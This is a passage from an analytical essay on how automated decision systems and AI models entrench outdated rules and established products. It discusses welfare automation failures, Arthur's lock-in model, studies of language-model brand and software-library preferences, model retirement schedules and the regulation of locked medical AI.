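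In the Netherlands, the most rigid element was an interpretation of the law. The court adopted a milder reading in 2019, which shows that the statute had always allowed one. A model that learned from new data could not have supplied that reading, because the model predicted which applications contained errors and officials decided what followed from an error. Learning may even have reinforced the pattern. Engstrom describes how predictive policing software can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they find more crime because they are looking there. A benefits model trained on the results of its own checks could likewise keep selecting the same groups of parents. But "self-learning" can mean anything from constant updating to occasional retraining, so the Dutch case is weak evidence of how truly adaptive systems behave.

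Robodebt and the Dutch case show how long an agency can keep applying a wrong rule when its appeals process corrects only individual decisions or, as in the Netherlands, confirms the rule. Neither case involved an outdated rule, and Robodebt's formula was unlawful from the start. But the same weakness could allow a fixed model to keep applying a rule after its repeal.

### Engstrom's defence of automation

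Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, thinks critics of automation misjudge the system it would replace. In the American disability benefits system, some judges grant 10% of claims and others 90%. Child protection was deeply biased before any county used an algorithm, and a police force that can't use data will send out patrols on hunches. A biased program does harm on a large scale, but an agency can measure the program's bias and correct it everywhere at once, which is hardly possible with thousands of officials.

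Engstrom also argues that critics worry about the wrong technology. Many of the systems that failed notoriously, including one in Michigan that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, used simple if-then rules that anyone could have read on paper. But the agencies lacked the skills and money to supervise them. Meanwhile, the Social Security Administration built a more sophisticated tool that catches errors in judges' draft decisions. Strict rules that applied only to algorithms might deter agencies from adopting such tools and leave human hunches unexamined. He calls this view "realist" and expects courts to regulate most government automation by adapting existing law case by case.

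Engstrom is right about the comparison, and few people would want to bring back the official who gave girls smaller grants. But his argument is mainly about the quality of decisions at a given time, and an agency's decisions could become fairer while its rules become harder to change. Correcting a system centrally also requires someone who wants to do it, and officials chose not to correct Robodebt even though it would have been easy.

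Under American law as Engstrom describes it, appeals against single decisions do little to fix faults in a whole system, and courts mostly refuse to review an agency's choice of whom to investigate. The route he expects reform to take is therefore weak where automation does the most harm. He acknowledges this, and suggests that judges could reconsider their refusal to review those choices now that software makes patterns of enforcement visible.

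Agencies can also harden rules without any software. In the 1970s, the Social Security Administration adopted a grid, a table that determined the outcome of many disability claims from facts about the claimant. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The grid made decisions more consistent by reducing the discretion of the agency's judges, and anyone could read and criticize it.

### What a language model could do differently

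Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that automation sacrifices the expertise and flexibility that justify having agencies. Their opening example is Arkansas, which replaced nurses' home visits with a formula for deciding how much care disabled people needed. The formula cut an amputee's home care because he had "no foot problems".

A current language model given the man's file would almost certainly detect the mistake. It could also interpret a letter from an aunt in Florida who was applying for a child, or work out fortnightly earnings from a pile of payslips. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can use facts its designers didn't think to ask for, even though its weights are just as fixed. This would remove much of the digital rigidity that Bovens and Zouridis described.

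It would have helped much less with Robodebt. The scheme saved money by not collecting payslips, so a model would have had no payslips to read. The agency would also have instructed it to average income. In the German tests of amended statutes, models mostly followed the text they were given, which is useful if an office supplies a new law but dangerous if the text is an unlawful shortcut. A model might have pointed out that averaging contradicted the act, but the department's lawyers had already done so. In the Dutch case, officials could see that some parents had made small mistakes, but they thought the law left them no choice.

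A language model could make a wrong rule harder to find. Colorado's errors were in decision tables that an auditor could compare with the statute, and the state's release notes recorded the corrections. How a model interprets "household" isn't written in a table, so an office would have to infer it by running many test claims. People who receive nearly identical letters can quickly discover that they have the same problem. A model could also write each claimant a personal explanation that mentioned their job, rent and children, which could make a blanket rule look like hundreds of separate judgements.

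Discretion would also move again. Engstrom expects AI to shift it to managers, technologists and private suppliers. With a language model, much of it would go to the company that trains the model. By contrast, state employees wrote Colorado's decision tables and could correct them without asking a supplier to retrain a model.

Using a language model to flag cases that may need an exception is promising and avoids some of these problems. Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the result would be plainly unjust, but these clauses do little if nobody notices the hard cases. A model could read every file and pass the unusual ones to an official with the time and authority to make an exception. If the model missed a case, the claimant would be no worse off than under the formula alone, as long as they could still ask an official directly.

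### Language models in government offices

It is hard to say how many agencies use language models in individual decisions. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, counts more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts in the United Kingdom, worth a reported £3.35 billion, but these cover many kinds of software. Public registers are incomplete. A Dutch audit cited by Mark and Morison found that only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies reported were in the national register. Mark and Morison also find that since 2024 the United States, the European Union and China have moved towards lighter regulation of automated decisions.

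Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, quotes an American state agency as saying that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a large backlog of claims in a month. Ho considers it reckless to rush like this without safeguards. If a system did work out the rules for itself, officials would need to check its version against the statute, as Colorado should have done with its decision tables.

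The British Home Office has been more cautious. In 2025 it published the results of a trial in which a language model summarised interviews with asylum seekers for the officials deciding their claims. The summaries saved about 23 minutes per case, but the department withdrew 9% of them from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. A second tool, which helped officials search policy and information about applicants' home countries, saved about 37 minutes.

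The trial differed greatly from Robodebt because officials still made the decisions. The search tool can also retrieve new policy as it is introduced. The summaries carry a less obvious risk, because whoever writes the model's instructions influences which parts of an interview count as relevant. An asylum claim can depend on one odd detail, and if the summary omits it, an official short of time may never open the transcript to find it.

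## How models favour established products, firms and tools

An agency can keep applying an old rule because nobody with the authority to change it does so. Lock-in can also happen in markets, even though customers can buy something else. Economists showed decades ago that an early lead can be enough to keep customers with one product. An AI model that recommends products or picks software could make such a lead harder to overcome.

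### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, considered two technologies, A and B, that become more useful as more people use them. A popular program, for example, has more add-ons and more people who can answer questions about it. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them like A better and half like B better, but each also counts the existing users:

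value of A = a + r·n_A

value of B = b + r·n_B

Here a and b are the customer's own liking for each technology, n_A and n_B are the numbers of existing users, and r is the value that each existing user adds. Someone who likes A better will still buy B once

n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

Suppose, with invented figures, that every customer likes one product 7 points better than the other and that each existing user adds 2 points. Customers then follow their own taste until one product is ahead by more than 3.5 users, which means four. A run might go like this:

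| Customer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | A | B | B | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| Buys | A | B | B | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | A |
| A's lead | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The eleventh customer prefers B but buys A, because A's seven users are worth 14 points, while B's three users and the customer's own preference add up to 13. Every later customer buys A for the same reason. B could have won if the customers had arrived in a different random order, and on average one product gets four users ahead after 16 customers. The winning product may not be the one that would serve people best once everyone had it, because early customers compare the products as they are when they buy.

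Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, accept the mathematics but doubt that it describes many real markets. The standard example of an inferior winner is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat the faster Dvorak layout only because typists had already learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found that the main evidence for Dvorak came from a wartime US Navy trial in which August Dvorak was probably involved. A more careful test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They agree that accidents of history affect which product wins, and that people sometimes regret a choice when better information turns up. But they think people rarely stay with a product when they know of a better one and switching would be worthwhile.

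Their reason is that someone can usually profit from ending such a situation. The maker of B could have won the eleventh customer with a discount worth slightly more than one point. If B is much better, its maker can afford to lose money on early customers and earn it back later. This objection assumes that the maker of a better product can reach buyers and persuade them with a lower price or better quality. When an AI model draws up the shortlist, the maker also has to get the model to include its product.

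### Where a trained model enters

Suppose one customer in five now asks an AI model and buys whatever it recommends, and that the model always recommends A because A was better known when training ended. The next customer then has a 60% chance of buying A, because the 20% who ask the model all buy A and so do half of the other 80%. A's chance of getting four customers ahead before B does rises from 50% to 84% (1/(1 + (0.4/0.6)⁴)). If A already leads by two, its chance rises from 75% to 95%. If B gets ahead anyway, a fixed model will keep recommending A until somebody replaces the model or gives it newer information.

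A model can also change how useful products are. If it writes better code in one programming language than in another, it makes the first language more useful to everyone who uses the model, much as having many users would.

The calculation assumes that the model names A every time, whatever B offers. Experiments with brands have tested that assumption.

### A known brand against nine invented ones

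In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one skincare product from a list of ten. One product was a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. All ten had the same ingredients and price, a rating of 4.5 stars and 5,000 reviews. A model that ignored names would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash picked it in all 670 trials, in English and in Chinese.

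The preference was easy to overcome. In a direct comparison, the models chose the real brand less than 5% of the time when the invented one had clearly better specifications. Chu and Hou also varied one feature at a time. They estimate that the unknown brand would be chosen half the time if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. These figures are interpolations, because even the smallest advantage they tested usually took the unknown brand past 50%.

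The average combines very different results from individual models. With the smallest rating advantage, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. No rating advantage in the test raised Claude's figure above about 43%. Results also depended on the strength of the established brand. In a smaller test with USB cables and batteries, the unknown brand with the smallest rating advantage beat Duracell 67% of the time but Anker only 43%.

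Liebowitz and Margolis expect challengers to make offers like a 7.3% discount, so these results mostly support them. Across a wider set of trials, Chu and Hou attribute 82.4% of the variation in rankings to price, rating and reviews, and only 1.2% to the brand, but that split depends on how much the researchers varied each feature. Among products of middling quality, where the details gave the model little basis for choosing, the real brand's average rank was 1.5 and the invented brands' was 5.6. Many competing products are about equally good, so the brand could decide a lot of sales.

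### When every challenger makes the same claim

Marketing copy can help an unknown brand as much as a higher rating. Chu and Hou left the specifications identical and added a sentence to the unknown brand's description, falsely claiming that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 people had confirmed that it worked. The brand's success rate rose from about 4% to 73%, roughly the same effect as raising its rating by 0.17 stars. Sales pressure, such as a warning that stocks were limited, barely helped.

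The next experiment again used ten products and varied how many of the nine challengers were described in this language, while the real brand's description stayed neutral. The figures are the percentages of recommendations that went to the real brand.

| Challengers making the claim | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
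| 1 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 14.3 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 71.9 | 21.9 | 71.9 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 89.4 | 46.9 | 91.2 | 75.4 |
| 9 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 84.9 | 93.8 |

When only one challenger made the claim, it received four-fifths of the recommendations. When all nine made it, the claim no longer set any of them apart, and the models went back to recommending the established brand. Challengers still needed the claim, because in 1,414 trials where only some of them made it, the models never recommended one that didn't. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, since each challenger does better by making the claim, but when all of them make it they end up nearly where they started.

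In a real market the established brand would advertise too, and it is more likely to have a genuine trial to cite, so a lone challenger would probably gain less than it does in the table.

### A new firm without reviews

Each invented brand started with 5,000 reviews, a record that a new firm lacks. If one buyer in fifty writes a review, 5,000 reviews represent 250,000 sales. Chu and Hou did not test a product with no reviews, but the models they tested responded strongly to review counts, so such a product would very likely lose to an established one of the same quality and price.

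This brings back Arthur's process in a different form. A recommended product sells more and collects more reviews, which makes the model more likely to recommend it again. This happens even if the model's weights never change, because the list of products it receives includes the reviews. A newcomer could cut its price, but these experiments don't show how large a discount would make up for having no reviews. It could also pay for a real clinical trial, which it could do without first gaining a quarter of a million customers. That would work best if shopping platforms checked such claims, since the invented trial persuaded the models and cost nothing.

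A careful human shopper would also hesitate to buy an unreviewed face cream. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show that models treat newcomers worse than people do. But relying on models could make shoppers' judgements less varied. Among a thousand shoppers, a few will try the unknown brand out of curiosity and write its first reviews, but none will if they all follow a model that picks the known brand every time.

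### Being named at all

Shoppers often ask a model for a product, such as a good cordless drill, without listing any brands, so the model has to supply the brand names. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, using six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with web search off. They asked each model 40 times for up to five brands in each of five categories.

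The models named DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi in every list of drills. They never named Craftsman or Black+Decker, which are also large and old, or L.L.Bean among hiking jackets. A brand's prominence in consumers' minds, as measured by a market research firm, was a weak predictor of how often the models named it. The best predictor was how often people searched for the brand on Google, although both searches and mentions by the models could reflect something else, such as general interest in the brand.

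So models don't always recommend established brands, even ones they have learned about. Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists when Malthouse and colleagues described a shopper's needs in detail, and in 81% when they used phrases from Craftsman's own marketing. L.L.Bean rose only to 5% with detailed needs, but to 89% with its marketing phrases. A firm founded after the training cutoff is worse off than either brand, because its name isn't in the weights and no description of a customer's needs can bring it up.

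AI systems can keep recommending the same brands for months. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, put 250 questions about business and consumer services to three AI systems in February and again in September. Brand shares were almost identical in both months, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This is unsurprising because two of the systems answered from fixed weights, but it means that seven months of competition made almost no difference to the recommendations customers received.

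Żatuchin also found that the systems' recommendations were spread more evenly across brands than revenue was. On the Gini index, where 0 means that all brands have equal shares, recommendations for ten business software brands scored 0.19, while the brands' revenues scored 0.81. Smaller brands on the list therefore had a larger share of recommendations than of revenue. But nearly all of these were already well-known companies, so the comparison provides little evidence about newcomers.

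Web search can help a newcomer compete with established brands. Chu and Hou built a simple retrieval system that passed the model only the five products most similar to the shopper's request. The similarity ranking ignored fame. The real brand ranked near the bottom and, without special marketing claims, never reached the model. A commercial search engine would probably rank famous brands much higher. Still, whoever designs the search step can weaken or strengthen the model's preference without changing its weights.

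### Programming languages and ready-made code

A model's preferences can take effect most directly in the software market, because the model often writes the code as well as recommending the tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages, using an automatic judge to check the answers. The table shows the percentage that passed on the first attempt in six of the languages. Python and Java are very widely used, Go and Rust are younger and growing, and Erlang and Racket have few users.

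| Model | Python | Java | Go | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 71.2 | 24.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9 | 68.6 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 1.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9 | 65.9 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.0 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 24.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37.0 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Gu and colleagues see a loop in which models have more code to learn from in popular languages, so they write those languages better, so more people use those languages. The figures for the rarest languages fit the first half of that loop. The weakest model scored 35 points lower in Rust than in Python, and the strongest scored 9 points lower, which suggests that better models need fewer examples. These models are now old, and current ones would very likely do better in every language.

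The scores near zero also call for caution. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's Erlang programs failed because they wouldn't compile. DeepSeek-V3 wrote nearly twenty times as many programs that passed, so details of format may have mattered as well as knowledge of the language.

The quality of the code a model writes with a library depends on more than the library's popularity. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 170 Python libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for common tasks. In one test, GPT-4o's code scored 90 out of 100 with the mapping library GDAL and 49 with its rival Shapely, though the two are about equally popular. Scores differed significantly in about 11% of the pairs of competing libraries. Which library scored higher often depended on the model, and more careful instructions narrowed the gaps.

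### What models choose for themselves

A model that can use a newer tool may still not choose it. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models coding tasks without saying which tools to use. For data tasks, the models used pandas (2010) in 58% of cases and never used Polars, a newer rival that was gaining admirers twice as fast as pandas. For web servers, they used Flask (2010) in 88% of responses and FastAPI (2018) in 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, choosing FastAPI slightly more often than Flask.

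The models also favoured Python where it was a poor fit. Twist and colleagues gave them descriptions of five projects that called for speed or close control of the machine, such as a trading platform that has to react quickly. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. In 83% of cases, the language the models named as best when asked was different from the one they used most. Other models showed a similar gap between knowledge and use with China's Civil Code.

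Coding agents, which work inside an existing project, use a wider range of libraries, but most of this variety probably comes from the people who set up the projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that five agents had proposed to public projects. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, while each model in the earlier study had used fewer than 40. But only 1.3% of the changes added a library that the project didn't already have.

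That is reassuring for the maintainers of a small library that already has users, since agents don't appear to be replacing it with a famous one. It is less reassuring if they want new users, because agents that almost never add anything leave existing projects with their original tools, and new projects get the model's defaults.

Ong and Vikati (2026) tested those defaults more directly in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They prompted Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 times, in four starter projects, with requests such as "add caching" that didn't name a tool. Their firm, Amplifying, sells such tests to software companies, so it has a reason to present the results as important.

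The newest model Amplifying tested favoured the newer of two tools for connecting a program to its database. Amplifying's *Drizzle* page reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, from 2019, 79% of the time and Drizzle, from 2022, 21% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. Amplifying gives both models the same training cutoff, August 2025, so newer data can't easily explain the switch, which presumably came from something in how Anthropic trained the later model.

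Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats the requests with Claude Fable 5. The most common choice changed in 6 of 19 categories, but Fable chose some leading products even more often. Stripe rose from 91% to 100% of choices for payments, and GitHub Actions from 94% to 100% for automated testing and release. Fable also wrote its own code instead of choosing a product 21% of the time, about twice as often as Sonnet 4.5. In one case it built a simple login system because the obvious product, Supabase, required an account that only a person could open. A newcomer that lets agents start without signing up might therefore have an advantage.

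These reversals suggest that one model's defaults are unlikely to cause permanent lock-in as long as customers move to new versions. They also show how much a supplier's business can depend on another company's training decisions. A customer who stays with Sonnet 4.5 will keep getting mostly Prisma, while one who moves to Opus 4.6 will get Drizzle, though neither product has changed. A default could also reinforce itself if developers train later models on code that earlier ones wrote, but that is a problem of systems that learn from their own use.

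### Evidence on what people actually adopt

A model's preference affects a market only if people follow it. The most cited evidence that they do concerns TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers state what kind of data each part of a program expects. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026), TypeScript use on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, grew by 66% in a year. In August 2025 it became the most used language there, with 2.6 million monthly contributors.

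GitHub attributes TypeScript's popularity partly to AI. In GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*, Idan Gazit argues that a model trained on far more TypeScript than Haskell, a less common language, will write TypeScript better, which affects the choice of language before anyone starts coding. TypeScript code also states its data types, which makes a model's mistakes easier to catch. But GitHub sells an AI coding assistant, and its *Octoverse* report claims only a correlation. The report also mentions the simpler cause that nearly every major toolkit for building websites now sets up new projects in TypeScript.

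In any case, TypeScript's rise is a poor example of a locked-in incumbent. TypeScript overtook Python, which models in the Twist study chose by default almost everywhere. If the models' preferences had decided the ranking, Python should have stayed ahead.

There is also some doubt about how far popularity attracts developers. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports an experiment on the main public collection of Python packages. In June 2023, the researchers raised the download counts of packages from a randomly chosen group of 4,814 and compared the group with 19,102 others. The higher counts did not lead people to download the packages more. The experiment tested only one kind of increasing return over a short period, and a popular package still has more guides and more people to ask.

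A similar comparison could measure the effect of models. When Claude's default changed from Prisma to Drizzle, the products stayed the same. If Claude users then adopted Drizzle for new projects faster than users of other assistants did, the model would be the likely reason. General download figures can't isolate this effect, because Drizzle was growing anyway.

Data from 2026 on what firms buy are mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said that their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Yet over the period that Malo and colleagues studied, bought software's share of US investment rose and installations of the commercial products they tracked grew. The survey doesn't show how much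 money the skipped purchases involved or whether the home-made tools worked well.

If building software in-house is becoming a serious alternative to buying it, this weakens established suppliers in a way that Arthur's model does not include. A firm that wants to leave a dominant product can have an agent write the few functions it needs instead of waiting for a rival to attract users. The firm still has to check, host and maintain the result, so simple tools such as PDF editors are easier to replace than large systems that many departments share.

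Sometimes AI displaces an incumbent. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had the advantage that Arthur described, because its questions attracted people who could answer them, and their answers attracted more people with questions. The site received about 207,000 new questions in March 2014, its peak, and 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, but Malo and colleagues cite research that found a further drop, relative to comparable forums, after ChatGPT's release.

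The collapse of a public question-and-answer site may help the tools that were popular in its best years, because models can learn from the long record of questions and answers about them. A library released in 2026 will have hardly any such record, so its makers will have to write most of that material themselves.

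## What keeps an old model in service, and what gets it replaced

A model that favours old products or applies a repealed rule can't do much to entrench them if its users replace it within a year. How long it stays in service depends mainly on when the institution chooses to move to a newer model and when the developer chooses to switch the old one off. Institutions have many reasons to wait, but in 2026 developers retire models so quickly that an office renting one over the internet often has to move before it wants to.

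### What a change of model costs

Suppose the benefits office's model gets 5% of claims wrong, and the office wants to notice if a new model would get 6% wrong. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it has to check this many claims for each model:

n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,200

If an assessor needs ten minutes per claim, assessing the new model's share alone would take nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of one person's work. Running both models on the same claims would reduce the number of claims needed. But the office would also want to test unusual claims, and a random sample contains few of those.

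The office's software may depend on the old model too. Staff will have spent months rewording the instructions to correct that model's tendencies, and a new model has different ones. Switching can also remove settings the office relies on. Some offices will have set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, to zero so that similar claims get similar answers. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the newest version of the company's interface returns an error if a program tries to set the temperature.

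An office that has trained its own variant of a model is in a worse position. OpenAI shuts down such variants together with the model they came from, according to its deprecation page. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can't create new variants through its self-service platform.

Budgets, contracts and approvals add to the delay. An agency can usually get money for a new system more easily than for retesting one that appears to work, and a five-year contract may name a particular version. Internal approval can take longer than the technical work. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes a US law on information security that offers agencies about 300 safeguards to choose from. Teams often have to implement all of them, which adds months and sometimes years. This happens because several layers of managers must sign off, few of them can judge which safeguards matter,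 and nobody wants to be responsible for leaving one out.

Pahlka mainly worries that agencies will fail to adopt useful AI. The approval process that makes adoption hard also protects the models they already use, because those have the required signatures and a replacement would still need them.

### Locked medical software and planned changes

Medicine has the most developed rules on changing a model after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes "locked" software from adaptive software. Healthcare Dive explains that a locked algorithm cannot change over time, so the same scan always produces the same result. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices using machine learning by June 2026, and that such devices are generally locked.

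A locked device can become less accurate even though nothing in it changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European device law, attributes this to shifts in patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions. The decline is easy to miss, and *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture it because a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event.

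Manufacturers had a reason to leave such devices alone, since an important change could require a new application. In 2019 the FDA suggested a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. It published final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The plan has three parts:

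- a description of the intended modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

For example, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, a lung-disease program, included a plan in its original application and later retrained the locked model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the new version could not do worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. The manufacturer then introduced the update without a new submission and locked the model again.

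*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the plan gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A manufacturer can also plan only for changes it anticipates. Retraining on next year's scans is easy to foresee, but a new type of model that makes the old design obsolete is not.

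China is stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that the national regulator doesn't allow devices to learn while in use. A new algorithm normally needs a new review, and so does new training data if it changes performance by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. A manufacturer therefore can't substantially change a device through many small updates without review, but it also needs approval for a clear improvement.

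### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends this approach to many other high-risk systems, including those that decide who receives public benefits. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. Changes that the provider defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt.

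The exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but it is less precise. The Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give, and its concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. As of November 2026, a proposed revision of the device law would add change plans there too. The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in late 2025.

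If a company sells benefits software built on another company's language model, replacing that model could easily count as a substantial modification unless the seller had planned for it. The burden would probably be lighter than in medicine, because providers of benefits systems can generally do the assessment themselves. Still, the law gives them a reason to keep the version they have already assessed. The assessment requirement also protects claimants from an untested replacement, so simply removing it would be a poor way to get old models replaced sooner.

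### How long developers keep models available

The table shows how long models from three companies have been, or will be, available to software developers. The dates come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's release notes, Google Cloud and, for the most recent changes, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the starting date is the one in the model's technical name, which can be days or weeks before its release.

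| Model | Start | End | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 30 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
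| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | October 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 2026 (planned) | 63 days |
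| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 56 days |

Most of these models lasted between 1 and 2.5 years, and an office that took six months to adopt one would have used it for less time than that. Most of the law in a model stays valid for that long, as the Thai citations showed. The very short intervals at Google are new and may not become typical. Anthropic, for example, doesn't expect to retire Claude Opus 5.5 before September 2027, a year after its release.

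Developers retire models mainly for reasons other than outdated knowledge. Anthropic does it to free computing capacity for new releases, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. OpenAI wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler, according to *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that passes on an email from the company. These reasons are strongest while competitors release new models every few weeks. If progress slowed, a model could stay on the market much longer, and its knowledge would have more time to become outdated.

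Falling prices also encourage customers to switch models before they have to. Google introduced Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026 at a lower price than Gemini 3.5 Flash, released two months earlier. But newer models aren't always cheaper to run. Releasebot records that Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon and its successor, Carbon, when an introductory offer ended on 30 November. Carbon may also generate more text while reasoning, which would add to the bill.

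A provider can retire a model before an institution has time to test the replacement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for most models but may give only two weeks for previews. If the benefits office needs eight months of checking, even six months' notice is enough only if several people share the work. An office in a hurry may accept the new model after testing it on a few dozen claims.

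The way a company retires a model also affects how users replace it. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Make, which sells automation software, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working. Google instead automatically redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This keeps the service running, but an office that misses the announcement may go on making decisions with a model it has never tested. Failed requests are more disruptive, but they force someone to choose a successor.

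Short service lives can also make old decisions harder to examine. If a claimant's appeal takes fifteen months, the model that assessed the claim may no longer be available to test. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models when it retires them. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again eventually.

An institution can sometimes keep an old model. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that lasts beyond the shutdown date, and Amazon's cloud service sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models. An agency that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers faces no retirement date. Slow approval makes these arrangements more attractive, so the most cautious agencies could end up with the oldest models.

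### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users have also resisted retirement, most visibly with GPT-4o. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default. After protests, OpenAI restored it for paying customers, then retired it for good on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The protests gave paying customers about six more months with the model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default. Software developers could still use dated versions afterward.

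Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts and in 38 languages, and used a language model to sort them by content. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative (a post could have two reasons). Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together. Of all the posts that Wu could classify, only 2.3% were mainly about practical ways of moving to another model.

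*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found relational attachment in about 27% of them. Some users had more practical complaints. One called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business", and others objected to a company choosing their work tools for them.

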